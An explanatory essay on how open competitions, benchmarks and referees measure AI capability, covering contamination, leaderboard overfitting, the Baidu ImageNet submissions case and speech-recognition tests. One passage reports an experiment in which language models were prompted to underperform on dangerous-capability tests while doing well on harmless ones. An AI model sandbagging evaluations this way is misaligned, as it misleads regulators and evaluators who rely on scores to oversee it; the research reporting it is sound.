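# Open competitions as shared measures of AI capability, and what is lost when they end

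## What does an open competition add to a benchmark?

In artificial intelligence (AI), a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which anyone can run at any time. An open competition is a recurring test that anyone may enter, with common rules and a scorer who is not an entrant. Both produce rankings of systems, and the questions from a finished competition are often reused as a benchmark. But a competition controls several things that a benchmark leaves to whoever runs it.

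In 1696 the mathematician Johann Bernoulli challenged his colleagues to find the curve along which a bead slides fastest from one point to another, and he received five correct solutions. Stolovitzky, Saez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2023), in *AI Competitions and Benchmarks*, call this perhaps the first benchmarking challenge, because the organiser already knew the answer and the entrants did not. In 1986 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, adopted a similar arrangement for machine translation. The organisers stated a problem, released public data that everyone could train on, and scored the results on private data. Regular contests in text search (TREC), robot football (RoboCup) and the prediction of protein shapes (CASP) began in the 1990s. Escalante and Kruchinina (2023), in *Academic Competitions*, list more than two dozen conferences and forums that had a competition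 programme by 2022.

### Terms

GPQA Diamond, a typical benchmark, has 198 difficult science questions with four possible answers each, and a model's score is the share it gets right. The definition in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) adds that a community of researchers usually picks the test as its common framework for comparing models. Rival groups have a shared measure when they accept the results as comparable because every model was tested in the same way.

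A hidden test set consists of questions and answers that entrants cannot see before they submit. For the AI Mathematical Olympiad, a contest on the platform Kaggle, an international team of mathematicians wrote new problems and hid them from the competitors.

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a system's training data. Eriksson and colleagues describe a 2023 demonstration in which two researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4 easy problems from Codeforces, a website for programming contests. The model regularly solved problems that the site had added before 5 September 2021, but it solved none of those added later.

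A test is saturated when the best systems score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) measure this by dividing the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by its standard error, which is roughly the gap that chance alone would produce. If the result is R, their saturation index is exp(−R²), which is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with its standard error. If the best model scores 94% on a 198-question test and the fifth best scores 91%, the index is about 0.91, or "very high".

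Of the 60 language benchmarks in the study, 29 had an index of 0.7 or more. That count depends heavily on the choice to treat a test of n questions as if it had only √n, which keeps very large tests from dominating the calculation. If all 198 questions are counted, the index in the example falls to about 0.28, or "low". Counting every question hardly changes the order of the benchmarks, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the finding that nearly half scored 0.7 or more. Saturation is also not always bad, because it can mean that systems have mastered the task.

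A self-reported score is a result that a developer measured and published about its own system. A verified score is one that an outside body measured under its own procedure. OpenAI reported 85.7% for its model GPT-5 on GPQA Diamond, while Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own tests of AI models, measured 84.5%, with a standard error of 2.2 points. Epoch AI compared one model from each of eight developers in this way and found no significant difference for any of them. Self-reported does not have to mean inflated, then, at least on a short multiple-choice test. (The "Verified" in the name of some benchmarks means something else, namely that people have checked the questions.)

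### Who depends on the scores

A developer can test its own system for months and examine whatever it likes, but a foundation deciding what to fund, a hospital choosing software or a government writing rules usually has to rely on published results. Benchmarks can also have legal consequences. Under the European Union's AI Act, as Eriksson and colleagues describe, they help decide which general-purpose models count as posing systemic risk and so face extra obligations. Developers and regulators also use test results in safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) points out that a test also loses its value for safety cases once several models approach a perfect score.

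In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 reported results and found that only one party had reported results for 98.2% of the pairings of a model with a benchmark. In 181 cases, several organisations had reported the same metric for the same model, and in 94 of these the scores differed by more than 5%. This is compatible with Epoch AI's more reassuring result, because Epoch AI looked at one simple test, whereas the larger collection includes tests with many more settings that can differ. Readers can seldom find out which setting was responsible, because 96.5% of the results lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the measurement.

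An outsider cannot correct self-reported scores by simply marking them all down, because developers sometimes have an incentive to score low. High scores attract customers and investors, but a developer may prefer a low score in front of a regulator, because a model that seems less capable may escape safety rules. Eriksson and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which researchers prompted GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus to do badly on tests of dangerous abilities while maintaining their performance on harmless ones.

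### What makes a contest neutral

Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025) make the fullest case for competitions in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*. They are present and former Kaggle staff, so they have an interest in the conclusion, but the mechanisms they describe can be judged on their merits.

The first thing an open competition adds is fresh questions, which remove the error that contamination causes. Sculley and colleagues propose treating a test as leaked once anyone shares it online or sends it to a model over a network. A contest can avoid this problem by scoring entries against answers that do not yet exist when teams submit them. In the CAFA 5 contest, 1,625 teams predicted protein functions that no laboratory had determined, and the organisers scored the predictions months later against newly published findings. The Konwinski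 Prize, a programming contest, freezes the submitted models for three months and then tests them on software problems reported during that time.

A static benchmark cannot do this. Its owner can keep the questions secret, but many companies offer their models only through their own servers, so the owner has to send the questions to those servers to test the models. Secrecy also may not be enough. Akhtar and colleagues found that benchmarks with private questions were about as saturated as public ones, but their sample included only four private benchmarks, too few to settle the matter.

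Equal conditions remove differences that come from the test set-up rather than the system. For AI models, the largest of these differences often comes from the harness, the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions. Epoch AI reports that changing only the harness moved scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming problems, by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Computing resources might matter too, and Anthropic ran another programming benchmark under six resource allocations to measure their effect.

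A static benchmark fixes the questions but not the conditions under which models are tested. In a random sample of 40 technical reports on models that anyone can download, Türkoğlu (2026), in *The novelty exposed*, counted 8 whose developers had rerun the rival models under one set-up, and 22 that had copied some or all of the comparison scores from elsewhere. These figures are approximate, because language models did the counting and no human has checked it. An outside tester can make scores comparable without a competition by running every model in one harness, though a standard harness may understate the ability of a model that works best with its maker's own tools.

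An open competition gives every team the same deadline, so nobody gains by entering late. Someone who takes a static benchmark two years after its release, by contrast, may have seen the questions, the published solutions and the methods of everyone who went before. But a deadline may shut out good work that was not ready in time. Sculley and colleagues answer that combining the submissions to a Kaggle contest brings little or no improvement over the top entries, so the contest must have extracted nearly everything the data had to offer. That is good evidence about the methods people had at the time, but weak evidence about methods invented later.

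The outside scorer is meant to prevent what Stolovitzky and colleagues call the "self-assessment trap". Researchers who evaluate their own method also choose the data and the metric, and can favour themselves without intending to. For example, a developer could put each question to a model many times, take the most common answer, and publish the result beside rivals' single attempts. Epoch AI looked for signs of this on GPQA Diamond and found none. When only the scorer has the answers, the entrant no longer makes such choices. If the scorers also do not know whose entry they are judging, the assessment is blind, and this guards against favouring a famous laboratory too.

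An open competition that publishes every result, including the poor ones, removes selective reporting. With a static benchmark, developers choose which of their scores to release. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the reports on GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 give no result for MMLU or MATH-500, two older tests on which the strongest models now score near the top. Saturation is a good reason to omit them, but cost and marketing are also possible reasons, and readers can't tell from the omission which one applied. A full table of contest results has no such gaps for the systems that entered, and its low scores help readers judge how hard the task was and see which approaches failed.

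None of this guarantees a good test. In a Kaggle contest on finding artificial signals in radio telescope data, the organisers had processed the files in order of their correct labels, so competitors could get the answers from the timestamps. Contests tend to expose such mistakes quickly because thousands of people are looking for an advantage, and most benchmarks don't get that much scrutiny. It is harder to notice when a test measures the wrong thing. Eriksson and colleagues cite an image classifier that seemed to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays but was detecting the drains that doctors insert to treat them. Even a neutral contest on the same images would have ranked that classifier highly.

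### How a shared measure fails

The most obvious way a competition can fail is by ending. The ImageNet challenge, in which systems sorted photographs into 1,000 categories, ran from 2010 to 2017, and a smaller image contest, PASCAL VOC, ended in 2012. Anyone can still use the images as a benchmark, but there is no longer an organiser to collect new ones, set a date and score the entries.

A contest can also continue without its strongest entrants. Its results are still correct for the systems that took part, but they no longer show outsiders how the most advanced systems perform. The contest's own rules can keep those systems out. Kaggle's most secure format requires competitors to hand over their models, which then run on an isolated machine with no network connection. This protects the questions very well, but a company that sells access to a secret model has every reason to refuse to hand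 it over.

An organiser can also come to depend on an entrant through money, ownership or access to the systems under test. Kaggle belongs to Google, which develops its own AI models, as Sculley and colleagues disclose. Nothing in their account suggests that Google has influenced a result, but outsiders cannot easily rule out influence when such a tie exists. If rivals stop trusting a measure, it is no longer shared, even if the scoring is honest.

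The remaining failure is that an old test stays in use after its questions are known. This is the least visible failure, because scores keep appearing as before. OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 as a set of 500 problems, each reviewed by three software engineers, and announcements of new models routinely included scores on it. The company stopped using it in February 2026. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), every leading model it examined, including models from Google and Anthropic as well as its own, could reproduce the original solution or the exact wording of some problems. One task required a parameter named "edit_only", which the instructions never mentioned. GPT-5.2 solved the task, and its written reasoning included information about the parameter from the software's release notes. OpenAI also audited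 138 problems that an earlier model had often failed, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Scores could therefore be too low because of flawed problems or too high because of memorization.

OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best models' pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited that test too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and retracted the recommendation. The audits were detailed, and OpenAI published findings that reflected badly on its own earlier choices. Still, OpenAI decided when each test was no longer useful and which one should come next, even though its own models were among those the tests were supposed to compare.

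## How does a referee stop entrants from fitting their systems to the test?

Hiding the answers does not fully protect a test, because every score the referee returns reveals a little about them. An entrant who submits often enough can use the scores to fit a system to the test's particular questions, so that it does better on them than on other questions of the same kind. Statisticians call this overfitting. A referee can make it harder by limiting how often entrants submit or how much each score reveals. The case for such limits depends on how much damage repeated testing does.

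### What repeated testing does to a score

Suppose a system can answer 80% of all questions of some kind, and a referee tests it on 1,000 of them picked at random. The standard error of its score is the square root of 0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000, or about 1.3 percentage points. The score will usually be within 2.5 points of 80%, and it is about as likely to be too low as too high.

Now suppose a developer builds ten variants of the system, all with a true accuracy of 80%, and publishes only the best score. If the ten scores vary independently, the highest will on average be 1.54 standard errors above the true accuracy, or about 82%. The average gain rises to about 3.2 points with 100 variants and about 4.1 with 1,000. In practice, variants of one system tend to fail on the same questions, which makes the gain smaller. If their scores have a correlation of 0.75, the best of ten gains about one point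 instead of two.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) starts from a general formula for this slow growth. If someone fixes k models before seeing any scores and tests them all on n random questions, the probability that at least one score is wrong by more than ε is at most 2k × exp(−2ε²n). Setting this bound to 5% and solving for ε gives √(ln(40k)/(2n)). On 1,000 questions, that is 4.3 percentage points for one model and 7.3 for a thousand models. The error grows roughly as √((log k)/n), so a long test can judge a very large number of models.

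This only works if nobody chose the models in response to earlier scores. Otherwise, the list of k models is no longer fixed. It would have to include every model an entrant might have built after every possible series of scores, and the number of such models grows exponentially.

Blum and Hardt describe an attack that exploits this and requires no knowledge of the subject. On a test of yes-or-no questions, the entrant submits many sets of random answers, keeps those that score at least 50%, and takes the majority answer to each question. The kept submissions are right slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these small advantages. On 1,000 questions, the combined answers would score about 57% after 100 random submissions and about 71% after 1,000, but they would still score only 50% on new questions. Picking the best of 1,000 random submissions would give about 55%. In this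 worst case, the error grows as the square root of k/n, without the logarithm.

### How the Ladder works

Kaggle's main defence is to split the hidden answers in two. One part is used to score the public leaderboard during the contest, and the other, which gives no feedback, decides the final ranking. This protects the prizes but not the public leaderboard. Kaggle also limits how often teams can submit and rounds the scores, but in 2015 it rounded them to five decimal places, far too fine to hinder the attack.

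The Ladder is a rule for deciding which scores to reveal. The referee compares each submission with the team's best score on the leaderboard. If the new score is higher by more than a set step, the referee publishes it, rounded to a multiple of the step. Otherwise the referee repeats the old score. With a step of one point and a previous best of 80%, a submission that scores 81.4% moves the team to 81%. A submission that scores 80.6% or 60% leaves the team at 80%, so the team cannot tell a small gain from a large drop.

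With a step of one point, a team's published score can rise at most about 100 times, however many submissions it makes. A list of when the score rose, and what it rose to, contains all the feedback the team received. There are so few possible lists, and therefore so few models the team could have built in response, that the formula for fixed models applies again. With a well-chosen step, the leaderboard's error is at most on the order of the cube root of log(kn)/n. This guarantee is weaker than the one for models fixed in advance, but it depends on the number of submissions only through its logarithm. Blum and Hardt also prove that no leaderboard can guarantee an error below the order of the square root of (log k)/n.

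They tested a version of the Ladder that sets its own step size. In a simulated attack on a leaderboard with 4,000 hidden answers, Kaggle's method scored the worthless final submission well above 50%, while the Ladder's error stayed small. They then replayed 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle contest on judging photo quality, and the Ladder produced almost the same rankings as Kaggle had. That contest had little overfitting, so the replay shows only that the Ladder would have done no harm there. The replay also shows that a narrow lead may not be meaningful, since only two of the nine submissions just below the leader on the public leaderboard differed significantly from it on the private data.

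The simplest form of the Ladder assumes that each team has one account. If an entrant has more, the number of test questions needed to keep the error within a given limit grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts, according to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015). For an entrant with 30 accounts, the organiser would need about 30 times as many questions. This is hardly practical, so a referee also has to find out who is behind the accounts.

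### The ImageNet challenge

The organisers of the ImageNet challenge, which had 1,000 categories of object, used a much simpler defence than the Ladder. They kept the test labels secret. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) explains that they gathered pictures from the web and paid online workers to check whether each one showed the object in question. From 2012 entrants had about 1.28 million labelled images for training and a validation set of 50,000 more, also with public labels, for checking their progress. The test used another 100,000 images.

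A photograph labelled "strawberry" might also contain an apple, so each system could give five answers and was counted as right if one of them matched the label. The top-5 error is the share of images for which none of the five matched the label.

The organisers published the test images without the answers, and teams uploaded their predictions by a deadline about four months after the data came out. The organisers had also considered publishing the answers and letting teams score themselves, but this would have left too much room for overfitting. Another option was to keep both the images and the answers secret and run every team's software themselves, but they thought this infeasible at such a scale. After each contest, a server kept scoring predictions for the rest of the year, with a limit of two submissions a week per team.

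The winning errors below for 2010 to 2014 come from Russakovsky and colleagues. The later errors and the numbers of entries come from Park, Liu and colleagues (2017), *Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC) 2017*. The numbers include entries in the contest's other tasks, such as locating an object in a picture.

| Year | Winner's top-5 error | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | 35 |
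| 2011 | 25.8% | 15 |
| 2012 | 16.4% | 29 |
| 2013 | 11.7% | 81 |
| 2014 | 6.7% | 123 |
| 2015 | 3.6% | 157 |
| 2016 | 3.0% | 172 |
| 2017 | 2.3% | 115 |

A University of Toronto team achieved the large drop in error in 2012 with a deep neural network, which learns its own visual features from the images. The runner-up, from the University of Tokyo, had an error of 26.2%. The gap of almost ten points was too large to come from chance or from picking the best of many variants, because the test had 100,000 images. The organisers did the scoring and had no entry of their own to promote. The vast majority of entrants in 2013 used the same kind of network. Escalante and Kruchinina call the contest a catalyst for deep learning in computer vision, though not the source of its methods.

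By 2014 the best systems were close to human performance, at least on this narrow task. One of the researchers practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500 test images with an error rate of 5.1%, against 6.8% for Google's winning system on the same sample. A second person, who practised on only 100, had an error rate of 12.0%. Many of the human mistakes came from fine distinctions, such as those between dog breeds, or from forgetting that a category was on the list.

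As errors fell, the gaps between leading companies narrowed, and small advantages began to matter. Russakovsky and colleagues wrote in 2014 that they had never had a problem with researchers abusing the server. ImageNet (2015) then announced that a team from the Chinese company Baidu had used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions between 28 November 2014 and 13 May 2015. The limit for one team over that period was about 48. The team made more than 40 submissions over five days in March.

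The Register (2015) reported that Baidu had claimed a record error of 4.58%, compared with 4.8% for Google and 4.94% for Microsoft. The statistics above suggest how much the extra submissions could have helped. With 100,000 images and an error near 4.6%, the standard error is about 0.07 points. The best of 200 equally good variants would gain about 0.18 points on average if their scores varied independently, and Baidu's lead over Google was 0.22 points. Very similar variants would gain less, but a team that used the scores to decide what to try next could gain more. Nobody outside Baidu knows how much either effect contributed to the lead. The organisers' description of the possible advantage as "small but potentially significant" seems about right.

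The organisers told the team that its results were not directly comparable with those of others, and asked it not to enter the challenge or use the server for 12 months. The team's leader, Ren Wu, apologised for what he called a mistake. Baidu later dismissed Wu, who told AIwire (2015) that the team had broken no rules and that the allegation of cheating was baseless. The case shows the value of a referee who can see the submission records, since rivals could not have learned from the published paper alone how many attempts lay behind the score. But the submission limit had failed for more than five months, because it applied to accounts and the organisers did not know who owned them.

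The annual contest ended two years later. ImageNet's *beyond ilsvrc* (2017), the page for that July's workshop, announced that the workshop would mark the last of the competitions and discuss what remained unsolved. The journalist Jack Clark (2017) had already concluded from the low error rate, in *Issue 43* of the newsletter Import AI, that systems had exhausted much of what was interesting in the challenge and might even be overfitting. On the day of the workshop, ImageNet (2017) announced that Kaggle would host the tasks from then on. Researchers could still get a score from someone else, but they lost the yearly event at which everyone's results came out together.

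### Did years of reuse spoil the test?

Most published ImageNet scores came from the 50,000 validation images, whose labels anyone could download, rather than from the secret test images. Researchers usually used the validation images both to develop their models and to test them. There was no referee and no limit on attempts, and the images stayed in use after the contest ended. If repeated testing is as harmful in practice as in the worst case, it should have badly inflated these scores.

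Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, looked for this damage by recreating the test. They collected new photographs that had been uploaded at about the same time as the old ones to Flickr, an image-sharing site and one of the original sources. They gave online workers nearly the same instructions as before and a similar screen, and assembled 10,000 new images, ten for each category. They also made a smaller set of 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny pictures in ten categories. Then they took models from about a decade of research and tested them on both the old and new images.

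Every model did worse on the new images. On ImageNet, accuracy counting only a model's first answer fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best model on the old images fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, the Toronto network of 2012, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. On CIFAR-10 the drops ranged from 3 to 15 points. But the order of the models hardly changed. The model that led on the old ImageNet images came third on the new ones, with the same rounded score as the new leader.

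Chance cannot explain drops of this size, since a score on 10,000 images is usually within one point of the model's true accuracy. Later models lost less than early ones. If overfitting had caused the drops, later models should have lost more, because they had benefited from more years of tuning on the same images. Each extra point on the old ImageNet images came with about 1.1 extra points on the new ones, and on CIFAR-10 the figure was about 1.7.

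Recht and colleagues favour the explanation that the new images were slightly harder. They had recorded what share of workers picked each image as an example of its category, and they used these shares to assemble two more test sets from the same pool. The models scored 2.1 points higher on average than on the original test when given the images that workers had picked most often. They scored 3.2 points lower on images that at least 70% of workers had picked, and 11.8 points lower on images chosen to match the original's pick rates. All three sets contained correctly labelled photographs from the same source, and reviewers would probably have accepted any of them as a fair test.

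A simple model can show why harder images would lower scores without changing the ranking. Suppose each system has a skill s, each image has a difficulty d, and the probability of a correct answer is Φ(s − d), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the difficulties are normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², a system's average score is Φ((s − μ)/√(1 + σ²)). Raising μ lowers every score, but the system with the highest s still comes first. Recht and colleagues offer this only as an illustration, because real systems can be good at different kinds of image.

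Their explanation is incomplete. Workers picked the images in the matched set 73% of the time on average, and those in the original set 71% of the time. By this measure the new images were no harder, yet the scores fell by almost 12 points. One possible reason is that the pick rates came from as few as ten workers per image, so some difficult images may have looked easy by chance. This would be the same best-of-many problem, but with images instead of models. Recht and colleagues also acknowledge that their experiment could not detect a form of overfitting that lowers every model's score by the same number of points.

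Detecting that requires old and new questions drawn at random from the same collection, which many Kaggle contests have in their public and private data. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared the two sets of scores in about 120 Kaggle contests and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. This is stronger evidence on this point than the ImageNet experiment because the comparison does not depend on recreating a test set. But it is a weaker guide to what would happen without a referee, because Kaggle limited submissions and entrants knew that private data would decide the prizes, so they had good reason not to tune their systems to the public score.

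One possible reason for so little overfitting, when the theory allows so much, is that researchers behave rather like the Ladder without meaning to. If they ignore small changes in a score and build only on clear improvements, they use little of the information about the test that scores provide. Another possible reason is that they choose from a narrow range of models. Everyone trained similar networks on the same training images, and nobody would have considered a "model" like the majority vote of random guesses. Recht and colleagues found little evidence to favour one explanation over the other.

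There is also evidence that the old test misled people through its labels. *Are we done with ImageNet?* collected new labels for the validation images with a more careful procedure, and found that the gains of recent models were substantially smaller than on the original labels. This is compatible with the results of Recht and colleagues, who had deliberately copied the original labelling procedure for their new images. A model that had learned the quirks of that procedure would keep its advantage on those images but lose some of it when the labels improved.

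So strict limits on submissions are less necessary than the worst-case formulas imply if the purpose is to see which methods are clearly better. Ten years of almost unlimited testing left the broad ranking of image classifiers intact. The limits matter much more when leading systems are a few tenths of a point apart and a company wants to announce a record, as in Baidu's case. Even strict limits would not have revealed that a model scoring 83% could drop to 72% on photographs that look much the same, because finding that out required collecting new photographs.

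### Why language models are a harder case

These results are less reassuring for language models. The image classifiers in the study learned from a fixed set of training images that did not include the test, but language models learn from huge collections of text that may include it. Through this contamination, a model can fit the test without its developer getting any feedback from a referee. A limit on submissions would not have prevented the memorization that OpenAI found on SWE-bench Verified.

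Many of the tests are also far smaller. If a developer scored ten variants independently and published only the best result, that score would exceed the variants' true accuracy by about 0.1 points on ImageNet's 100,000 test images, assuming a true accuracy of 95%. On the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, assuming a true accuracy of 85%, it would do so by about 3.9 points, which is more than many of the gaps between leading models. Developers can pick the best variant before any outsider sees the model, as some did through private testing on LMArena, which ranks chatbots by users' votes.

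Repeating the measurement independently only partly solves this. Language models often give different answers to the same question, so a new run will expose a developer who published the luckiest of several runs. But if the developer picked a variant because it happened to do well on the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond, it will do well on them again when an outsider runs the test. Epoch AI's scores on GPQA Diamond closely match the developers' own, but that does not show that the models would do as well on a new set of questions.

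## What happened to speech recognition when its government tests stopped?

From 1987 to 2009, US government agencies regularly tested how accurately computers could turn speech into text. Companies kept comparing their systems on recordings from the government's 2000 telephone test, and in 2016 Microsoft announced that its system transcribed those calls as well as people did.

### A guard against fraud

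In 1969 John Pierce, a research executive at Bell Laboratories who had supervised the development of the transistor, attacked speech recognition in a letter to the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America*. He wrote that it attracted funders much as schemes for extracting gold from the sea did. He complained that researchers built elaborate systems that did little or failed in obscure ways, and that nobody gained any clear knowledge: "The work has been an experience, not an experiment". Three years earlier, a committee he led had persuaded the US government to stop funding machine translation.

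In *Fred Jelinek*, an obituary of the man who led IBM's speech research, Liberman (2010) writes that the letter did even more damage than the committee's report. For about a decade, most American groups outside IBM either left the field or worked on very limited problems, such as recognising single words from a small vocabulary.

Charles Wayne started a new speech programme at DARPA in 1986. All the groups in it worked on the same task, with the same training and test material and an automatic score that DARPA had fixed in advance. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, ran the tests. Church and Hestness (2019), in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, write that no other sort of programme could have won funding in America at the time. (Some histories say that DARPA began with machine translation, but Liberman puts speech first.)

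At first, DARPA mainly wanted to convince sceptics that their money was safe. In a 2011 conference abstract for the American Association for the Advancement of Science, Liberman wrote that an attempt to guard against fraud had become a very effective way to spread technical knowledge. Because every group took the same test, each could see whose methods worked better than its own. Newcomers also got a well-defined problem and data that would have been expensive to collect. Many researchers complained that the frequent tests made them feel they were back in kindergarten. But the scores kept improving gradually, and DARPA could use them to justify decades of funding before there was a profitable product.

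Liberman is not neutral, since he founded the Linguistic Data Consortium, which distributes the recordings and received its first money from DARPA. The tests were not the only reason for the progress. A preview of Liberman and Wayne's own history of the programme, published by AAAI, an association of AI researchers, also mentions strong multiyear funding, larger data sets and faster computers.

### Counting wrong words

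The groups in the programme argued about how to keep score before they settled on the word error rate, as the speech researcher John Makhoul recalls in a talk summary printed by Church, Liberman and Kordoni (2021), in *Benchmarking*. The scoring software lines up the system's text with a reference transcript, in the way that gives the fewest errors, and calculates

word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words spoken.

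Suppose someone says the ten words "and it was raining so we took the early train", and the system transcribes them as "it is raining so we took the early train yeah". It deleted "and", substituted "is" for "was" and inserted "yeah", so its word error rate is 3/10, or 30%. A system that inserts many words can score above 100%.

The formula gives every word the same weight, so missing a "not" counts the same as missing an "a". The scoring rules also reward some tactics that have little to do with understanding speech. NIST treats hesitations such as "uh" as optional, so a system isn't penalized for leaving them out but may be penalized for getting one wrong. Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016) therefore deleted every hesitation from the output of Microsoft's system before scoring it, as they report in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*.

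### How the series ended

The early tests used spoken commands with a small vocabulary and a controlled grammar. Later tests used newspaper text read aloud, then news broadcasts, then telephone conversations, in which people interrupt and correct themselves. In 2002 NIST combined several kinds of speech in a test series called Rich Transcription, which was open to anyone.

At about that time, DARPA gave its researchers five years to cut the error rate on conversational speech by a factor of five. Speech Technology Magazine's *What's New in Government-sponsored Speech Recognition Research* put the rate on telephone calls at 25–30%, so the goal was roughly 5–6%. IBM's winning system in 2004 had an error rate of 15.2%, according to *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (2015).

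The series ended in two stages. According to the list of rounds in NIST's *Rich Transcription Evaluation*, the October 2004 round was the last to include telephone calls and news broadcasts. The rounds of 2005, 2006, 2007 and 2009 covered only meetings in English, and there were none after that. NIST's pages give no reason. In October 2012, more than three years after the last round began, NIST's website still described the series as continuing.

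Saturation does not explain why the telephone tests stopped. IARPA's *Babel Overview* (2011), a set of slides from the research agency of the US intelligence services, includes a NIST chart that puts human error at about 2–4%. The best system of 2004 made several times as many errors. The ImageNet challenge, by contrast, ended when errors were already very low.

A more likely reason is that the government's needs changed. From 2006 to 2011 DARPA ran a programme called GALE, in which NIST tested systems that translated foreign speech and text, particularly Arabic and Chinese, for soldiers and analysts. NIST's *Speech Analytics* describes its later open tests, which included searching recordings for keywords in a new language each year and detecting whether a recording contained speech. NIST did test transcription again, but mainly for cases that ordinary commercial products handled badly.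 Its *OpenASR20 Challenge Evaluation Plan* (2020) set out a contest for languages with little training data, and its OpenSAT series, from 2017 to 2020, concentrated on difficult acoustic conditions. This pattern is consistent with NIST testing whatever its government sponsors need, though it does not prove that money was the reason.

### The test that companies kept

The telephone test of 2000 had two halves, each with 40 speakers and a little over 21,000 words. In the Switchboard half, strangers discussed a topic the organisers had given them. In the CallHome half, friends and relatives talked about whatever they liked, which made the speech more casual and harder to transcribe. *Deep Speech*, a 2014 report on a system from Baidu, gave results for the full test but remarked that researchers often gave new results on the Switchboard half alone.

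The old test, Switchboard, was convenient. *Challenging the Boundaries of Speech Recognition* (2019) notes that the data cost little or nothing, came with few restrictions and had a well-documented set-up. Researchers at IBM also found that methods that worked on Switchboard tended to work elsewhere.

But the test's organisers had probably overlooked that 36 of the 40 Switchboard speakers also appeared in the standard training data, some in as many as eight conversations. In the IBM report *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017), Saon, Kurata and colleagues called this the biggest problem with the test, because their models were very good at memorizing speech patterns.

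Microsoft researchers Stolcke and Droppo checked whether their system benefited from having heard some of the test speakers in training (*Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription*, 2017). Its average error rate was 5.9% on the familiar speakers and 7.5% on the other four. Human transcribers, who had not been trained on anyone's voice, had error rates of 6.0% and 7.7% on the same two groups. This suggests that the system did worse on the four new speakers because they were harder to understand, not because it had memorized the familiar ones. The human comparison is a good control, though with only four new speakers it could have missed a small advantage from familiarity.

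Saon and colleagues also worried that years of testing on the same calls had led to overfitting. They scored their models on four other sets of calls from the government tests of 2002 to 2004, which had been out of use for more than a decade. One series of improvements cut a model's error on Switchboard from 8.0% to 7.2%, a relative reduction of 10%. On the four other sets, the relative reductions were between 8% and 12%. The progress on Switchboard was therefore real, much as Recht and colleagues found for ImageNet. But error remained higher on the other sets, at 9.6–10.7% after the improvements, so anyone who saw only the Switchboard score would have overestimated how well the model handled telephone calls.

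### Who measured the people?

For years, researchers gave the human error rate on such calls as 4%. The figure comes from *Speech recognition by machines and humans* (Lippmann, 1997), but Xiong and colleagues found that Lippmann's only source for it was a "personal communication".

Microsoft's researchers made their own measurement of human accuracy. Microsoft already sent recordings to a transcription company every week, and one week the researchers included the 2000 test without telling the transcribers. One person transcribed each recording and a second corrected the text. Like Microsoft's system, both heard only short segments from one side of the call, so they could not use the rest of the conversation to work out an unclear word.

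IBM's experiment was much more thorough. Its transcription company, Appen, knew the purpose of the work and chose people with good records. After studying the conventions of the official transcripts, three of them separately transcribed all the calls, and a fourth checked their work. IBM then used the most accurate of the three as its measure of human performance.

| Word error rate | Switchboard | CallHome |
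|---|---|---|
| People, measured by Microsoft | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| People, measured by IBM | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| Microsoft's system, 2016 | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| IBM's system, 2017 | 5.5% | 10.3% |

Microsoft announced that its system had reached human parity. IBM's system was more accurate on both halves of the test, Switchboard and CallHome, yet Saon and colleagues said that it had not reached parity on Switchboard and that parity on CallHome was "a distant dream". The two companies had compared their systems with different human transcripts. If they had swapped transcripts, IBM could have claimed that its system was clearly more accurate than people, and Microsoft could not have claimed parity.

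Microsoft's lead over people on Switchboard was about 21 words out of 21,400, and Stolcke and Droppo confirmed that it was not statistically significant. It was therefore fair to call the result "parity", but not "better than people". IBM's human figure was somewhat flattering to people because it came from the best of three transcripts. After checking, the three had error rates of 5.1%, 5.2% and 5.6% on Switchboard, so IBM's system had beaten one of them. On CallHome, however, even the worst of the three had an error rate of 7.8%, far lower than either system's.

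Much of the difference on CallHome came from small words. Microsoft's transcribers left out "I" 73 times, and IBM's best transcriber did so 20 times. Transcribers working quickly may skip such words because they add little, but they have a reason to be careful if they know a researcher will count them. Stolcke and Droppo suggest another cause, that IBM's transcribers could listen to the whole conversation.

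Microsoft and IBM measured different things, and neither was wrong. Microsoft measured how well ordinary professionals transcribe on an ordinary day, which is what a business would want to know when deciding whether to replace a transcription service. Testing whether machines could hear as well as people would require something closer to IBM's experiment, and even IBM could have used more transcribers or let them discuss doubtful words. Stolcke and Droppo accept this and call human performance "a moving target".

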